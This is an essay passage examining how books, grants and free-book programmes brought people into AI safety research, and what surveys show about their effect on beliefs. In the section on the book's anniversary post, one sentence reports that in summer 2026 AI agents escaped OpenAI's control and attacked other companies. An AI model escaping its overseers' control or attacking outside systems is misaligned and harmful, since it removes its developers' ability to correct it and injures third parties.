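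All of these people were already engaged with the subject before the grant. Russell had signed the newspaper article of May 2014, Christiano had been writing about the control of advanced AI since at least 2012, and MIRI had worked on little else for years. The Oxford half of the new centre was Bostrom's institute, which dated from 2005. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make it the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The money gave these groups more time and more staff, and the people it added to the field were the new hires.

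Established academics who had not made their names in AI safety are better examples of new entrants. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, won a grant to study how a learning system could detect that it was failing to cope with a new situation. Manuela Veloso, a past president of the same body, won one for making AI systems explain their decisions. Their projects built on ordinary problems in computer science, so their research may have changed only slightly. But a professor who makes even a small change can bring students into the topic, and those students may spend their whole careers on it.

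In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it was very unlikely that FLI's competition would have funded the extra proposals without its contribution. It thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it was far from clear that most would. Open Philanthropy made these estimates while justifying its own grant, and it said in the same document that it did not expect to be able to tell with confidence whether the projects were succeeding.

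The book's share of the credit is the product of several such guesses. If a third of the 37 teams did alignment research, and half of those would have worked on something else without the money, then the money added about six teams to the field. The book deserves credit for about one of them if it raised the chance of Musk's donation by 20 percentage points, and for about five if it raised the chance by 80 points. These fractions and probabilities are invented, but the field was so small in 2015 that even one extra team was a noticeable addition.

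The competition could also have put people off. More than 250 applicants got nothing, and Open Philanthropy said it contributed partly to keep talented applicants from becoming demoralised and giving up on safety research. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and a laborious application were partly to blame, and that this helped explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the method behind all of today's leading AI systems. The programme therefore attracted fewer of the specialists the field would later need most.

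Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk also came partly from personal ties. It had named the subject a priority by March 2015, and its disclosures list staff who had worked with Bostrom or run MIRI. Some of them had surely read *Superintelligence*, but they already knew its author or his allies.

Influential readers could provide money, but they could also help make the topic respectable among the colleagues a young researcher needs. The results were mixed. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes AI safety as a "nascent research community" despite high-profile endorsements from Russell and Bostrom. The field still had no independent conference, but safety workshops and panels had become a regular part of the main machine-learning conferences. A doctoral student in 2021 could therefore present safety work to people who might later hire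 them.

### Researchers who came without the book

Some people began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, or despite disliking the circle around it. One of them, who had worked at OpenAI, commented on *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author worried that the field had become too uniform. The commenter had started before reading Bostrom, and knew of MIRI but did not like its approach. Their background was in numerical algorithms, which gave them a habit of asking how a system behaves when its calculations contain small errors.

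The writing may still have affected this person, who came to think that many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions needed only modest repair. But the book clearly didn't recruit them. They started thinking about safety in detail when they began talking to Christiano and others who already worked on it, and they learned a great deal from these researchers. If colleagues recruited this person, the book could still have contributed by recruiting those colleagues.

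The post's author thought such people were rare, but said this was only an impression. Another commenter replied that many active safety researchers, perhaps a majority, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but agreed with only parts of them. The commenter gave Russell, Amodei, Christiano and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as examples. Both claims could be true, because most of the field could have met the ideas through the same few writers and then rejected much of what they read.

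The author's complaint also helps explain why surveys may overstate the book's influence. In the author's experience, people in AI safety often treated outsiders as not worth talking to until they had absorbed "all of *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky". If newcomers have to read a book to join the conversation, almost everyone in the field will have read it, whatever first brought them there. Someone who entered the field because of a friend or a lecture may then credit the book instead.

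Such a requirement has drawbacks too. The post's author worried mainly that people with the same intellectual background would make the same mistakes, and cited Ben Garfinkel's criticism that the classic arguments conflated the jump to human-level AI with the jump from there to superintelligence. The requirement could also have kept out capable people who disliked the assigned reading. The former OpenAI researcher disliked MIRI's approach and entered the field anyway, but others with the same reaction may have chosen another subject.

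### An essay and two books for different readers

Urban published his two-part essay on Wait But Why in the last days of January 2015, a week after FLI had announced Musk's gift. The essay therefore played no part in the donation, and its effect must have come mainly through ordinary readers. Urban writes for a general audience about subjects that interest him, and he was not trying to recruit researchers. The evidence that he nonetheless helped to do so comes from the surveys and interviews described earlier, in which the blog had introduced a fair number of people to the surrounding ideas. The effect could be indirect, as it was for Ondrej Bajgar, whom the essay first led to machine learning and a job at IBM.

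Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) was much closer to an invitation to do research, because it gave computer scientists a problem to work on as well as a reason to worry. It argued that engineers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Russell was also a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and he could offer persuaded students a place to do the work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he had founded at Berkeley in 2016. He later took the argument to a broad public in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2021.

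The centre and Russell's 2015 grant both preceded *Human Compatible*, so the book is partly a product of the research it might seem to have inspired. Its clearest influence is on how people describe that research. When Dean and colleagues state the question by which the AI safety field judges its work, they adapt it from Russell. This concerns the content of the research and is little evidence of whether more people were doing it.

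*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, starts with machine-learning systems that had already gone wrong, such as software that gave courts biased estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The book then works towards the longer-term question of how to give a machine the right goals. A machine-learning student who found Bostrom too speculative could recognise the field in Christian's account. Christian was reporting on the research and was not recruiting for a programme of his own.

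Neither Russell's book nor Christian's appears among the written works in the main table of the 2023 survey, although both were fairly new in the years it covered. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the respondents came largely through EA and field-building networks, and these two books were better suited than most to reaching academics outside them. The useful figure, which sales do not provide, would be how many students and researchers changed their topic after reading one of the books, compared with similar people who had read neither.

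### AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 as a free website. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people had visited the site within a few weeks and that 166,000 had watched the team's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team also appeared on the New York Times's *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI.

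The post reports audience figures but nothing about people entering the field. A visit may last ten seconds, and the people most likely to finish a long technical forecast may already follow the subject closely.

The team instead wanted readers to challenge the forecast and write rival scenarios, and was delighted when someone did. The next steps it mentioned were more blogging, policy recommendations and further rounds of a war game for people who work on AI policy. The war game may be a better route into the AI safety field than the website, because it puts a small number of people with relevant jobs in a room with the authors.

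By 2026 the emphasis on policy was stronger. In July the AI Futures Project published a plan for the years to 2040, in August it published proposals for regulating American AI companies, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. The July plan came with a list of suggestions for further work, which is closer to recruitment than anything in the original scenario because it gives persuaded readers next steps.

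The forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed the scenario a year later. Its forecasters had worked on the timelines and had thought the authors expected progress too soon, but they found many specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. A forecast that comes true should persuade more people than one that fails, but the same events would also alarm people who had never heard of the forecast, which makes its effect hard to measure.

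### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) called Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name MIRI's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares announced it as a big push to get the world onto a different track. Urban, who had written about AI for a popular audience in 2015, helped promote the book by endorsing it and holding an online conversation with Soares for people who had preordered it.

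*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list. In a fundraising appeal at the end of that year, MIRI (2025) said that the authors' interviews and other appearances had received millions of views, and that several members of Congress had told its staff that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and did not know how far the lawmakers' interest would lead to action. The appeal does not include sales figures or a count of readers who went into research.

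MIRI was hardly looking for alignment researchers by then. Its main work was technical until about 2022, but it has since turned to warning about superintelligence and working out how governments could halt the race to build it. It still supports a small amount of alignment research. For 2026 it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it on governance. It expected new staff to cost between $0.6 million and $1 million, enough to add a few people to the AI safety field, mostly writers and policy specialists.

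Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may also steer readers away from alignment research. Bostrom described a problem that clever people should start solving. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can solve it in time with anything like present techniques, so governments must prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A student who accepts all of this has a stronger reason to work on a treaty than on a technical method, though one who accepts only the danger and is more hopeful about the remedies might still choose alignment research.

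Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, raises a different doubt about recruitment. She traces roughly the first two-thirds of the book to arguments that circulated on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. Many people have entered AI safety since then, and plenty of them disagree with MIRI. People who enjoy this kind of argument online have had well over a decade to come across it, so most new recruits would have to be people who don't read such blogs. A bestseller is a sensible way to reach them.

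Tone could affect who responds. In his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think moderation keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and ready for a plain message. Both could be right about their own audiences. If so, a message that draws a large public audience might put off machine learning professors, whom alignment research needs more.

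Some organisations tried to give readers a next step. On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions, help with running reading groups and possibly free copies. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made a page for the book's readers, *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, which offered a newsletter and an introductory textbook. Pages like this could provide much better evidence of the book's effect on careers than bestseller lists. If the centre asked new subscribers what they did for a living, and asked again two years later, it would at least know how many of the book's more interested readers had changed careers.

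MIRI seems to want better evidence, since its appeal mentions a need for someone to assess which kinds of communication work. In the comments below the appeal, one reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had been great successes and how MIRI knew. A MIRI employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk". Such judgements usually rest on impressions like this one. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. MIRI therefore knows roughly what it spent, but has no figure for how many researchers the field gained as a result.

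The book's influence on politicians is easier to see. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January. Senator Bernie Sanders went to Berkeley for a filmed conversation with Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo, which he posted in March. *触媒としての人工知能* ("AI as catalyst"), by the Japanese writer and translator yomoyomo (2026), recounts the conversation and notes that Sanders was already uneasy about the speed of AI progress. Like Musk in 2014, he may have sought out people who could explain a worry he already had.

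Yomoyomo's review of the Japanese edition, written the month before its planned release, shows how the book can affect a reader without converting him. He sides with critics who see AI as a normal technology and has little sympathy for Yudkowsky's camp, but he thought the book's reasoning described a possibility that nobody should dismiss out of hand. A survey might record that as a change of belief, even though he was no closer to changing career.

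The anniversary post came out in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked other companies. The authors recounted those events and offered 1,000 free electronic copies because they needed "all hands on deck". Anyone who read one and entered the field that autumn would also have had the news as a reason.

The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Obsolete* in the same period, and it quickly became Amazon's top new Kindle release in technology. Lovely wants readers to move from worrying about their own use of chatbots to organising against the companies that make them. He is giving his share of the royalties to Irreplaceable, a non-profit on whose board he sits, and he recommends it to readers who are already convinced. Irreplaceable has called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 to demand a freeze on AI, so readers who take his advice will meet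 campaigners before they meet any alignment researchers.

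## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality and the free-book programmes

HPMOR hardly mentions AI, whereas *Superintelligence* and the books that followed it argue openly that advanced AI is dangerous. Even so, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd both list HPMOR among their influences, and Alex Turner read it a year before he read Bostrom. Admirers of the novel have also tried to use it for recruiting by giving printed copies to teenagers who win mathematics and science competitions. These programmes are worth studying because the organisers chose their readers, knew roughly how much they spent and, in Russia, kept the readers' contact details.

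### How the novel leads to AI

In Yudkowsky's version of the story, an Oxford professor has raised Harry on science books, and the boy already knows a good deal of psychology when he leaves for Hogwarts. On the train he gives Hermione a classic puzzle, in which she has to find the rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit by suggesting other sets of three. Most people suggest only sets they expect to fit, such as 10, 12, 14, and so never discover that any three rising numbers will do. Yudkowsky had already written about mistakes like this in his essays on LessWrong, and he meant the novel to teach the same material more entertainingly.

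The story also encourages readers to share Harry's sense of responsibility. He treats death as a problem somebody ought to solve, and he believes that anyone who sees a disaster coming has to make sure it doesn't happen, even if a teacher or official is supposed to be in charge. A reader who shares this attitude and later becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone will find it hard to leave the matter to others.

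In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Mikhail Samin (2025) asks for help with a programme that sends the novel to prize-winning students in Russia. In the discussion that followed, he argued that the book matters mainly because it gives people certain values and makes them act. He thought its hints about AI were much less important. One hint, which most readers will miss, is an inscription on a magic mirror that names "coherent extrapolated volition" when read backwards. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

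The novel led readers to places where they encountered the argument about AI. Yudkowsky published it under the pen name Less Wrong, and his notes to readers pointed them to the website of the same name, which hosts his essays on reasoning and AI. Some readers went on to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley. Others attended SPARC or ESPR, summer programmes in America and Europe for mathematically gifted teenagers. At any of these they were likely to meet people who worried about AI, and some who worked on it.

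Most people drop out of a route with so many stages. Suppose that one reader in ten becomes a regular on LessWrong, one in twenty of those decides to work on AI risk, and one in ten of those gets a job. The novel then produces one new worker for every 2,000 readers. These rates are invented, but at rates like these the novel could be an important source of recruits even though nearly all its readers end up in other careers. Doubling the share of people who get through any one stage doubles the number at the end, so a workshop or a training place can matter as much as the book.

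The novel had enough readers for this to work. The data behind Gwern's *HP: Methods of Rationality review statistics* contain 33,332 reviews left on FanFiction.net by 2017. The number of readers could be lower, since one person could review many of the 122 chapters, or higher, since most people who read a story online never review it.

It is less clear that the novel changed the readers who ended up in the field. In a LessWrong discussion of whether the site should promote the novel on its front page, one user suspected that it made no substantial difference to most readers' lives, and that the readers it did affect were probably "rationalist types" already. The user admitted having no actual information, but a novel longer than *War and Peace* is likely to select for readers who already enjoy long arguments about how to think.

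### The 2019 grant for olympiad winners

If the novel works only on unusual readers, it makes sense to give it to people who are likely to enjoy it and able to do the research. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants with money from EA donors, to give copies of HPMOR to the winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and EGMO is a similar contest for girls.

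The fund's managers recommended the grant, but the fund never paid it. The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the managers' choices, and a private donor paid for the books before the Centre had decided. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), includes the books in a total of $923,150. The official record of the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), gives a total of $875,150 because it leaves out the books and one other grant.

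About 600 students normally compete at the IMO and about 200 at EGMO, and roughly half of them win medals. The grant therefore came to about $35 per student if every contestant got the novel, or about $70 if only the medallists did. In the same round, the fund gave Turner $30,000 to spend more of his doctorate on alignment research and Rob Miles $39,000 to make videos about it. To match the value of Turner's grant, the books needed to add only one researcher as productive as him for about a year.

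One of the fund's managers explained on the forum why the books should go to mathematicians. The applicants had also asked about other competitions, and the manager had considered contests with more of an engineering focus. But a mathematics medallist who liked the book could go on to SPARC or ESPR and meet many other former contestants there, while winners of other contests had fewer programmes to move on to. The manager was therefore relying on these later stages as well as on the novel, and the fund supported them too. Its largest grant that round, $150,000 to CFAR, was more than five times the price of the books.

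Many commenters disliked the idea. One doubted that HPMOR was worth its extra cost over other books, and pointed out that a link to Peter Singer's TED talk on effective altruism would cost nothing. The same critic argued that if the aim was to teach reasoning, people who had just won a mathematics olympiad needed it less than almost anyone, and surely knew Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. This critic was also unhappy that the applicants, a group called EA Russia, had apparently promised the books to the organisers before they had the money. Another objection was that 2,000 printed pages were an expensive way to say very little about EA or AI.

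The point about reasoning is the weakest of these. Skill at proving theorems doesn't protect anyone from the mistake in Harry's number puzzle, and it has little to do with choosing a career. The cost is a more serious problem. If a paperback on AI risk costs $10 and the novel costs $50, the novel has to be five times as likely to bring a reader into the field. Its defenders had to argue that a teenager would read the novel but not the paperback.

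One defender of the giveaways wrote that a full set of hardbacks looks like a real prize and strongly encourages people to try reading it. Giving only the first volume would save money, but readers would then have to send an email or visit a website to continue, and the defender expected this to put off more of them than the length of the whole set would. The same person had printed a copy some years before and lent it to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the novel from a link. If all five read it, the printed copy gained four readers. But these borrowers knew the lender, who could ask how they were getting on with the book, and a medallist who receives a set at a ceremony has no one to check in like that.

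Another defender approved of the novel saying so little about EA. They argued that nobody should try to persuade IMO contestants to join the EA community, and that it is better for contestants to learn to think well, independently and about the long term. This is a good answer to worries about manipulating teenagers but a poor argument for using the books to add alignment researchers, because a medallist who read the novel, thought independently and became a number theorist would count as a success by this standard.

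The 2020 IMO could have provided some evidence, but the pandemic changed it from an in-person contest in St Petersburg in July to a remote one in September. Contestants sat the papers in their own countries, so the organisers could not hand the winners a set of books in person. Samin, who had no part in the grant, later wrote that the recipients should have returned most of the money. When a critic raised the grant again in 2025, nobody in the discussion could name a medallist whose career it had changed or cite any attempt to find one.

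### Books for Russian olympiad winners

That critic had mistaken Samin's project for the 2019 one and accused him of spending $28,000 on copies of a free novel without contacting the recipients. Samin replied that he had only learned of the grant in 2019, to his surprise, and that no EA money had paid for printing his books.

Samin's funding came from Russian fans of the novel. A crowdfunding campaign raised 11 million roubles, a record for Russia according to prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, which seems to be a translated copy of the project's own announcement. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin wrote that he had printed 21,000 copies, each a set of three hardbacks, and sent 11,000 to the campaign's backers. More than half of the copies therefore went to people who already liked the novel enough to pay for it.

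In December 2022 he began sending them to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. Winners had to apply through an online form. Within a few weeks he had sent 400 copies, and about 250 of those students had also asked for a Russian edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he bought for them.

By January 2025 the number of students had reached 1,500, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its counterpart for programming, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Libraries that asked for the novel had received another 2,126 copies. About 6,000 remained, and Samin was asking LessWrong readers what to do with them.

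About five in eight of the first recipients asked for *Human Compatible*. This is the project's most encouraging figure, because that book does argue that AI could be dangerous. Many may have asked for it without much intention of reading it, since it was free and they were already filling in a form. Still, the project put a serious argument about AI into the homes of some 250 talented students, a few of whom would probably not have bought the book themselves.

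Samin's books were much cheaper than those in the 2019 plan. Delivery to a student's door cost about $5 on average. If the campaign's 11 million roubles covered the printing, each set cost around 520 roubles to produce, or less than $10. Printing and delivering sets for the 1,500 students therefore cost about $20,000, not counting the extra books or anyone's time. If one of those students became an alignment researcher because of the gift, the project would have recruited that person for less than the fund gave Turner for part of his doctorate. At that cost, a success rate of one in 1,500 could justify the project, but it would be very hard to detect.

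The gift could not have much effect on whether some of these students read the novel. Samin mentions that some had read it before they applied, usually because of his earlier efforts. He also thought that a fairly high percentage of pupils at Russia's specialist science schools must know of the book by now. Friends may have recommended it to pupils at these schools even without the gift.

A reader of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* on LessWrong made a suggestion that could help with this. The reader wrote that clever children from remote places often don't reach the national olympiad but may enter a mathematics tournament held in many cities. The reader's knowledge was about 35 years old, and Samin believed that the national olympiad now pays for travel. However, he was already giving copies of the novel to participants in the tournament's summer conference, and giving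 it to children who had never heard of it would probably have a larger counterfactual effect than giving it to the best-known prize-winners.

Samin did not expect the book alone to be enough. He preferred to give copies to students rather than to their school libraries because he then had the students' contact details, and he wanted somebody to use them. In January 2025 he had no time to do so, and others in the Russian-speaking EA community were busy. As far as he knew, the only follow-up had been an email to some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. He reports that a couple of them became fellows. He wanted Russian-speaking researchers to go through the list of medallists, send the promising ones a short account of the risk from AI, and offer them a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of time for most such researchers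 than most of the technical work they could be doing.

The proposal fits the career histories in which a friend or a student group led someone who was already interested to apply. It also suggests that the project had spent its money on the easier part of the job. After two years it had 1,500 addresses and many satisfied readers, but nobody with a few free hours a week to write to them.

Some people objected to the whole approach, including a LessWrong commenter who said that picking out high-value targets and getting them to help the EA community looked like a "cult tactic". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided they should. Any company that recruits at a university does something similar, and the students had asked for the books. However, they expected an entertaining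 novel about science and magic, and some might be annoyed to learn that the sender hoped to interest them in a career. Stating that aim on the form would address most of this problem.

Two IMO medallists disagreed about the plan in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion. One did not consider olympiad medallists an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other, who had got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, found the plan extremely reasonable.

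### What the ratings measure

On 1 May 2026 the project published *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* on LessWrong. The main result was that over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. The post relies for its details on a page that Anthropic's model Claude generated from the project's statistics, and it warns that Claude may have made mistakes in details other than the data.

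The score would be very good for any novel, especially one this long, and it is evidence against critics who expected most copies to go unread. The strength of that evidence depends on how many recipients replied. If 1,000 of the 1,500 students rated the books, at least a third of all recipients loved them, but if 150 did, the same result would show only that about one in twenty loved them. People who gave up halfway through the first volume are also less likely to reply.

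Even if every student had responded, the score would not be typical of olympiad winners, because these students had applied for the novel. Many had first seen recommendations from popular scientists and literary critics, and some had already read it and wanted a copy to keep. Medallists who were put off by the idea of a 2,000-page Harry Potter story did not apply, so they could not lower the average.

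Enjoying the novel also doesn't show that a reader changed careers. A student can give it full marks and go to work for a trading firm, as Nanda nearly did. To measure the book's effect on careers, the project would have to ask its readers what they had studied since, whether they had looked into AI safety, and where they now worked, then compare them with similar students who had not received the book. Neither the ratings nor the project's list of addresses provides such a comparison group. Students who never applied are a poor substitute because they were probably less interested to begin with. The project still had 5,500 copies in May 2026, enough to offer them by lottery and follow all the entrants, whether or not they won a copy.

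The post also reports that the project had spent the crowdfunded money and was paying for the work with its own money. The project asked readers for ideas about what to do with the very capable people whose contact details it had. Samin had made almost the same appeal fifteen months earlier, and the stock of books had fallen by only about 500 since then.

### Did the novel bring in everyone from Russia?

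In the 2025 discussion, Samin wrote that, anecdotally, approximately everyone of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He added that an IOI gold medallist had contacted him a few days earlier and was working through ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs.

He is in a good position to know many of these people. However, he met them through printing the novel, and people who came to AI safety another way have less reason to contact him. People who share a favourite book are also likely to mention it when they explain themselves to each other.

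Suppose that 95% of the Russians in the field had read the novel before they entered. How much this shows about the novel's influence depends on what share of similar Russians who did not enter had also read it. If only half had, readers were about 19 times as likely to enter as non-readers, because there were 19 readers for each non-reader among those who entered and one for each among those who did not. If 90% had, the ratio among those who did not enter was nine to one, and readers were only about twice as likely to enter. If 95% had, readers were no more likely to enter than non-readers.

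Samin gives no figure for the people who stayed out, but his other remarks suggest that it is high. The crowdfunding campaign's backers received 11,000 copies, and he believes that a fairly high percentage of pupils at the right schools know of the novel. He also reports that the country's largest broker once advertised it for the New Year and quoted Yudkowsky. He says that Russian children who like mathematics and computer science would often enjoy HPMOR. This is a sensible reason to send them the book, but it also suggests that most Russian programmers of the right age had some contact with it, whether or not they ever thought about AI safety.

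Even a large difference between readers and non-readers would partly reflect who chooses to read the novel, because a teenager who wants to save the world is more likely both to finish HPMOR and to be interested in AI risk.

There is still a good argument that the novel mattered more in Russia than elsewhere. A student at Cambridge or Harvard could find a local group, a careers adviser and several books on the subject without having read Yudkowsky's fiction. A student in Novosibirsk had fewer alternatives, and Samin's description of a Russian-speaking EA community with nobody free to send some emails suggests that there were still few alternatives in 2025. A reader who says that a book brought her into the field is more likely to be right if she had few other ways in.

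Samin also hopes for a benefit that would not show up in a count of alignment researchers. Some of Russia's future machine-learning researchers will have read the novel, and he expects them to be easier to persuade not to build something that might kill everyone. This is possible, but it again depends on somebody making the argument to them later. It would also be even harder to check than a change of career, because the evidence would be people deciding not to do something.

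## Whether hearing the argument changes minds and plans

Russian olympiad winners gave HPMOR high marks, but nobody had asked them beforehand what they thought about AI. Other studies have tested the effect of the argument more directly, either by surveying people before and after they heard it or by randomly assigning them different texts. Most of these studies measured beliefs, such as how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Few measured what people intended to do, and hardly any tracked what they later did.

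### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought at the start and at the end.

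About 180 people came to the talk. An anonymous survey was filled in by 129 of them beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

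The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median jumps 20 points as soon as the middle person's answer falls in the next range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

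How much people shifted depended on how much they had already heard about the argument. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
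| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The self-described experts had not started with noticeably higher estimates than the newcomers, so they had about as much room to move up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able to interpret human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's case and made up their minds. There were also only ten of them. Even if experts in general moved up as often as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none in a group of ten did.

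The pattern is plausible even if the numbers for experts are unreliable. It suggests that the first exposure changes beliefs most, and that another book on the same theme will do little to change the minds of people who already follow the subject. However, Kestin and Soares didn't ask about familiarity until the end of the evening. People the talk had surprised may have decided by then that they had known only "a little" before, which would make the gradient look steeper than it was.

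The audience was not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Before Soares spoke, half the audience put the risk at around 50% or higher, whereas the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in a large 2023 survey put it at 5%. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are probably already worried, or at least curious. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a random person would react, but a better one to how readers of the book react, because those readers also chose it.

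Pressure to agree is a more serious problem. The audience answered the same questions again after an hour with a persuasive speaker, and could easily guess which answers he hoped for. Anonymity helps, but people also like to feel that they have learned something. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, though he and Kestin are open about the pressure and most of the other weaknesses.

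There was no control group either. This matters less than usual, since hardly anything else could have changed people's minds about AI within that hour. A control audience answering the same questions before and after a lecture on another subject would show how much answers change just because people are asked twice. To find out how many of the changes lasted, Kestin and Soares would have had to contact the audience again weeks later. Their statistical tests show that the overall rise was very unlikely to be chance, but not whether people changed their minds or were being polite.

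Forty people answered only the first survey. Some may have left because the talk annoyed or bored them. If none of the forty became more worried, the share of people who did falls from 33% to 22%, which is still a good result for one evening.

Kestin and Soares also asked about confidence and priorities. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But they didn't ask whether respondents planned to do anything about the risk. Few respondents were likely recruits, since only 13 of the 89 were students or postdocs, and another 13 were retired.

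### Headlines and slogans for the general public

Randomised experiments deal with some of these problems. They assign people at random to see a message or not, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference between their answers comes from the message.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out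 the results that look best.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one person in four had answered one point higher. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, where the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, a minute or two of reading had a real effect on survey participants who had not chosen to read about AI risk.

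The capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which combined what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. A reader may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one, and would then have little reason to change careers.

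They mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, accepts this as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but points out that institutions could still shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Such a shift could change the number of jobs in alignment research.

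Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. Signing would have been a small but real action. In their article, they list both among 19 outcomes but focus on beliefs and do not discuss how many people signed.

A year later, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act. They work for organisations involved in campaigning and policy, and wanted to know how to build public demand for regulation. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

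Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about dangers that nobody has experienced. These are reasonable guesses, but the survey did not test them. It had only three messages per theme, so one badly chosen message can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health would have scored about average without one message about an AI therapist. The method also produces only a ranking, so a message about extinction can come last and still move many people.

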